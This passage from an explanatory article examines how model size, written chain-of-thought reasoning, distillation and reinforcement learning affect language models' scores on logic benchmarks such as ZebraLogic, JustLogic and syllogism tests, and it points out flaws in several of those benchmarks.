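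Some of the gain is probably unrelated to logic. The 8-billion-parameter Llama filled in only 13.7% of individual cells correctly, although choosing permitted grids at random would get at least a quarter right. Many of its answers must have been missing or unreadable. The 70-billion-parameter Llama got 28.0% of cells right, while Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters got 41.2% despite solving fewer whole puzzles. Larger Llama models may score higher partly because they follow the answer format more reliably.

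Qwen2.5 has a similar curve. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives ZebraLogic scores of 3.4% at 1.5 billion parameters, 4.8% at 3 billion, 12.0% at 7 billion, 19.7% at 14 billion, 26.1% at 32 billion and 26.6% at 72 billion. The last step more than doubles the size, but the gain of 0.5 percentage points is well within sampling error. Larger size can also fail to help when a model misunderstands a single word. On the NEITHER/NOR questions, Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters scored almost the same.

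### A lead that comes from caution

*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 on arguments that a program builds from seven standard forms of inference and fills with unrelated sentences. In one problem, the premises are that either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark, and that each of these implies that fertilizers contain phosphorus. The model must judge whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given the premises, so guessing scores 33%.

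| Llama 3 | No examples | Three examples | Three examples with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 49.8% | 41.8% | 57.8% |
| 70 billion | 53.1% | 57.8% | 64.6% |

With the same number of examples, written reasoning adds 16.0 points for the smaller model and 6.8 for the larger one. The smaller model with written reasoning outscores the larger model without examples or written reasoning.

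The larger model's remaining lead comes entirely from one type of question. With written reasoning, the two models scored as follows by correct answer:

| Correct answer | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| True | 58.1% | 54.9% |
| False | 46.6% | 40.1% |
| Uncertain | 67.8% | 96.2% |

The 70-billion-parameter model answered "uncertain" to 56% of the questions, although that was the correct answer to only 35%. A flaw in the test also makes the questions whose answer is "uncertain" easy to recognise, because the statement to be judged usually does not appear in their premises. Chen, Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple rule that checks whether the statement appears in the premises and looks for negating phrases, and it scored 71.8% without any reasoning. On the questions where the rule fails, the smaller Llama scored 55.1% and the larger one 49.1%. There are few such questions, so the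 gap could be due to chance, and the smaller model may just be less inclined to answer "uncertain". Even so, the overall scores are poor evidence that the larger model is better at deduction.

General knowledge can also distort comparisons between model sizes, since larger models tend to know more facts. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed the premises from LogiQA 2.0, the 70-billion-parameter Llama still answered 48.3% of the questions correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing. On FOLIO without premises it scored 43.3%, only slightly more than always answering "true" would score. Larger models could therefore do better on LogiQA without being any better at using the premises.

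### Belief bias in syllogisms

A syllogism is an argument with two premises, such as "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk". This one is valid even though its conclusion is false. People often accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, which psychologists call belief bias.

Larger models might resist this bias better, but the evidence is mixed. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) found that larger PaLM 2 models reasoned more logically than both smaller ones and people. Even the largest made systematic errors, and the order of the terms, which is logically irrelevant, affected their answers.

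Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, found no steady trend with size among Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, although these came from different Llama versions. They measured bias as

bias = accuracy when validity and believability agree − accuracy when they conflict

Twelve of their 14 models had a positive bias, with an average of 10.8 points and a maximum of 46.9. But this measure also picks up a general habit of rejecting arguments. Half of the 160 syllogisms use nonsense words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. From the published totals, we can work out how many syllogisms of each kind the test contains:

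| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Validity and believability agree | 18 | 64 |
| Validity and believability conflict | 58 | 20 |

A model that answered "incorrect" for every argument would be right on 64 of 82 in the first row and 20 of 78 in the second. That gives a "belief bias" of 52 points, more than any model in the study had, even though the model's answers would not depend on what the conclusions say. The lack of a trend with size may therefore reflect differences in how readily the models answer "incorrect".

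### The best size for unwritten reasoning

A larger model can do worse under some conditions. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on facts from knowledge graphs and tested them on missing facts that follow from the others. For example, if A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then A is the grandfather of C. The models had to infer such rules from the data and choose among ten answers without written reasoning.

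After long training, error on the missing facts was lowest at an intermediate model size. Larger models overfitted, so they fitted their training data better but had higher error on the missing facts. A larger model could match the best result if the researchers stopped its training early enough. The intermediate size is therefore the smallest that suffices, and larger models need not do worse.

Wang, Tan and colleagues relate this size to the complexity of the graph, which they call graph search entropy:

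H(G) = N_e × (log λ + H_r)

Here N_e is the number of entities and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix. Log λ measures how unpredictable the next entity is on a random walk through the graph, and H_r measures how unpredictable the next relation is. Across their synthetic graphs, the best model size grew by about 124 parameters for each extra bit of entropy, or 0.008 bits per parameter. The same line predicted the best size well for a real graph of 14,505 entities. Adding entities or types of relation raised the best size, while adding rules barely changed it.

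This is far below the 2 bits of facts per parameter mentioned earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the lower one measures the complexity of searching a graph and the higher one measures stored information. Results were noisier when the facts were ordinary sentences instead of random numbers. As in the study of first-order queries described earlier, the premises are in the model's weights, so the law does not predict how large a model must be to reason from premises in a prompt.

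### What written reasoning adds

Written reasoning gets around the limit that the number of layers sets on a single run, because the model adds each token it writes to its input and runs all its layers again. A result from the last layer can then return to the first. A 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer has about 1,000 runs in which to build on earlier results, instead of one. Each token carries little information (about 15 bits with a vocabulary of 32,000), so the model has to break the problem into small steps.

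*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a theorem about circuits, which are networks of simple "and", "or" and "not" gates. If a circuit with T gates can compute the answer, so can some transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T intermediate tokens. The transformer's width has to grow only with the logarithm of the input length. Roughly, each token records the output of one gate.

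In the three-step Batman problem, the model could write "helpful", then "friendly", then "popular". Each conclusion needs only the rules in the prompt and the conclusions already written. In a SimpleLogic problem with 30 properties, forward chaining can add at most 30 conclusions, so a short text is enough for a proof of any depth. Writing out the conclusions also works for rules with several conditions, for which a few layers are probably not enough in general.

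The amount of reasoning a transformer can write affects which problems it can solve. As mentioned earlier, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers need more steps to find paths in graphs than a number that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the allowed number of steps lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that, with no limit on how much they write, transformers can carry out any computation a Turing machine can by using the written tokens to keep track of the machine's state and memory.

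These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They also don't make every problem easy. ZebraLogic puzzles are NP-complete, and no known method for solving NP-complete problems avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. Lin and colleagues point out that a model of fixed size may therefore need exponentially more tokens as the puzzles grow.

### Qwen3 with reasoning on and off

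Qwen3 models allow a direct test of the effect of written reasoning, because users can switch long reasoning on or off in the same model. With it on, the model writes its reasoning in a marked block before it responds. With it off, the software inserts an empty block and the model goes straight to its response, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes. That response can still include a few reasoning steps before the answer.

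The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the following scores, in percent:

| Parameters | BIG-Bench Hard, before instruction tuning | ZebraLogic, reasoning off | ZebraLogic, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 41.5 | 4.2 | 30.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 54.5 | 12.8 | 63.2 |
| 4 billion | 72.6 | 35.2 | 81.0 |
| 8 billion | 78.4 | 26.7 | 84.8 |
| 14 billion | 81.1 | 33.0 | 88.5 |
| 32 billion | 87.4 | 29.2 | 88.8 |
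| 235 billion (22 billion active) | 88.9 | 37.7 | 80.3 |

Switching reasoning on adds between 26 and 60 points at every size. The smallest model with reasoning on does about as well as the 32-billion-parameter model with it off. With reasoning on, increasing size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters adds 51 points, while increasing it from 4 to 32 billion adds only 8.

With reasoning off, scores do not rise steadily with model size. The 4-billion-parameter model scores 8.5 points higher than the 8-billion one, a gap too large to be sampling error on 1,000 puzzles. Before instruction tuning, scores on BIG-Bench Hard rise smoothly with size, which suggests that the irregularities come from later training. The Qwen developers put the two largest models through four stages, including reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. They trained the models with 14 billion parameters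 or fewer by distillation from larger ones. The table therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of training method.

With reasoning on, the largest model scores below the 4-billion-parameter one on ZebraLogic. On AutoLogi, another set of logic puzzles, it scores 89.0%, about the same as the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Its low ZebraLogic score may therefore come from something specific to that test, such as wrongly formatted answers or reasoning that ran past the 32,768-token limit.

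### Do all unicorns exist?

Written reasoning can also change how a model interprets a problem. Suppose that all unicorns are hairy and that everything hairy is a mammal. Traditional logic allows the conclusion that some unicorns are mammals because it assumes that unicorns exist. Modern logic doesn't assume this, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, used all 24 forms of syllogism that traditional logic accepts. Modern logic accepts only 15 of them, so a model that calls every argument valid scores 100% by the traditional standard and 62.5% by the modern one. These are the modern scores for English questions about things that exist:

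| Qwen3 | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.5% | 60.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.7% | 70.5% |
| 4 billion | 61.6% | 78.9% |
| 8 billion | 69.6% | 97.7% |
| 14 billion | 71.0% | 87.5% |
| 32 billion | 70.5% | 84.5% |

Without written reasoning, a fiftyfold increase in size adds only 8 points. With it, the 8-billion-parameter model does best, 13 points ahead of the 32-billion-parameter model. Llama 3 70B scores 62.5% because it accepts almost everything.

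Zang and colleagues interpret the low scores as a preference for traditional logic. But the test includes no argument that both systems reject, so a model that follows traditional logic gives the same answers as one that always answers "valid". The smallest Qwen3 accepted every argument with reasoning off, so it could be doing either.

They also credit the improvement to reinforcement learning, and conclude that distillation alone is not enough because a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1 did not improve in the same way. But Qwen3-8B, their clearest example, learned to reason through distillation, according to its developers. The two models differ in their starting weights, teachers and distillation method, and any of these could explain the different results.

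*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that switching reasoning on made 30 of 40 open models interpret "some", "or" or both more literally in everyday language. In conversation, "some" usually suggests "not all", but in logic it does not. Some of the gain on formal tests may therefore come from interpreting words closer to their logical meaning, as well as from making more deduction steps.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

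DeepSeek distilled R1, its large reasoning model, into smaller Qwen and Llama models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives these results for them:

| Distilled model | ZebraLogic | AutoLogi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4.9% | 19.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 37.1% | 63.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 59.1% | 78.6% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 69.6% | 74.6% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 71.3% | 83.5% |

The ordinary Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters score 12.8% and 24.9% on ZebraLogic. Learning to reason at length roughly triples the score at both sizes and brings the 70-billion-parameter model within 8 points of R1 itself, which scores 78.7%.

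Qwen3-1.7B scores 63.2% on these puzzles, 58 points more than the smallest distilled model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The two models are close in size, so the difference must come mainly from training. Qwen3's developers used two phases of distillation. In the first, the small model learned from answers written by larger models. In the second, it wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that a larger model gave to each possible next token, so it could learn from the larger model at the points where its own reasoning went wrong. Qwen3 also had different pretraining, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from this second phase.

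One experiment compares the second phase with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model after its first phase of distillation. AIME is a mathematics competition for school students.

| Further training | AIME 2024, average | AIME 2024, solved at least once in 64 tries | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
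| Second phase of distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gives a better result than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the computing time, but it needs a strong teacher model, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score without increasing the share of problems that the model could solve at least once. It seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. The experiment covered only mathematics, programming and general science questions, so the results could differ for deduction.

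### A small model with a long budget

We can use the rule of 2 × N FLOPs per token to compare a small model that reasons at length with a large one that answers briefly. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives no token counts for ZebraLogic, so we use counts from OpenAI's models. Lin and colleagues found that o1-mini and o1-preview wrote about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, including the visible answer, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote a little over 500. The prompt, including its solved example, is perhaps 1,000 tokens long.

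| Model | Tokens written | FLOPs per puzzle | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, reasoning on | 5,500 | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 63.2% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, reasoning off | 500 | 9.6 × 10¹³ | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 500 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 26.6% |

The small model solves more than twice as many puzzles as the 72-billion-parameter model with about a tenth of the computation. Qwen3 may write more than o1 does, but its 32,768-token limit caps the computation. If the small model reached that limit on every puzzle, it would need 1.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs by the same rule. Attention over such a long text would raise this to about 2.4 × 10¹⁴, slightly more than the 72-billion-parameter model needs.

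The comparison with Qwen2.5 also spans two generations of models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 is a better match, and it still uses about four times as much computation as the small model and scores less than half as high. The small model has to generate its tokens one after another, so its advantage in waiting time is smaller than in FLOPs. The estimate also leaves out the computation used to train the small model's much larger teachers.

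### Longer reasoning or more attempts

A model can also use extra computation to make many separate attempts at the same puzzle. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt each puzzle 128 times and chose the answer whose cells agreed best with the others. This raised its score from 31.7% to 37.6% and took about 70,000 written tokens per puzzle. o1-preview solved 71.4% with less than a tenth as many tokens. This difference fits the theory, because separate attempts do not build on each other, but o1-preview was also trained differently.

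GPT-4o solved 69.1% of the puzzles at least once in 128 attempts, so the main difficulty was recognising the correct attempt. Asking the model to check its own answer raised its score only slightly, to 33.0%, and a second check lowered it to 32.1%.

Longer reasoning has limits too. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview wrote about 400 hidden tokens per conflict. Beyond 30 conflicts, the number of tokens stopped growing, although harder puzzles should need more. DeepSeek R1 solved 98.4% of the puzzles in the easiest group and 28.5% in the hardest, where the 405-billion-parameter Llama solved none.

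### Small open models in late 2026

By the spring of 2025, small open models had caught up with OpenAI's full o1 model, an early leader, on ZebraLogic. With reasoning on, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters matched o1's score of 81.0%. On JustLogic, small reasoning models still scored far below large ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report 61.7% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from R1, 80.9% for R1 and 88.8% for GPT-5.5. The 14-billion-parameter model uses the older method of distillation, so its score may understate what a model of that size can do. GPT-5 had already solved every if-then problem in the ordinary-word and random-character tests described earlier.

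Newer open families, such as Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, also let users switch reasoning on and off, but reasoning does not always help. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters did equally well with and without reasoning on tasks such as handling the individual letters of a word, and Qwen3.6 with 27 billion did worse at recognising palindromes with reasoning on. The models were already close to perfect on many of these tasks, and written reasoning adds little to a task that needs no chain of deductions.

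All of these size curves come from decoder-only models and extend to 405 billion parameters. The matched comparisons between architectures stop at 8 billion parameters for models of equal size and at about 16.7 billion for the 9B-9B Gemma model. The models in those comparisons also lacked the long reasoning training that gave Qwen3 its largest gains.
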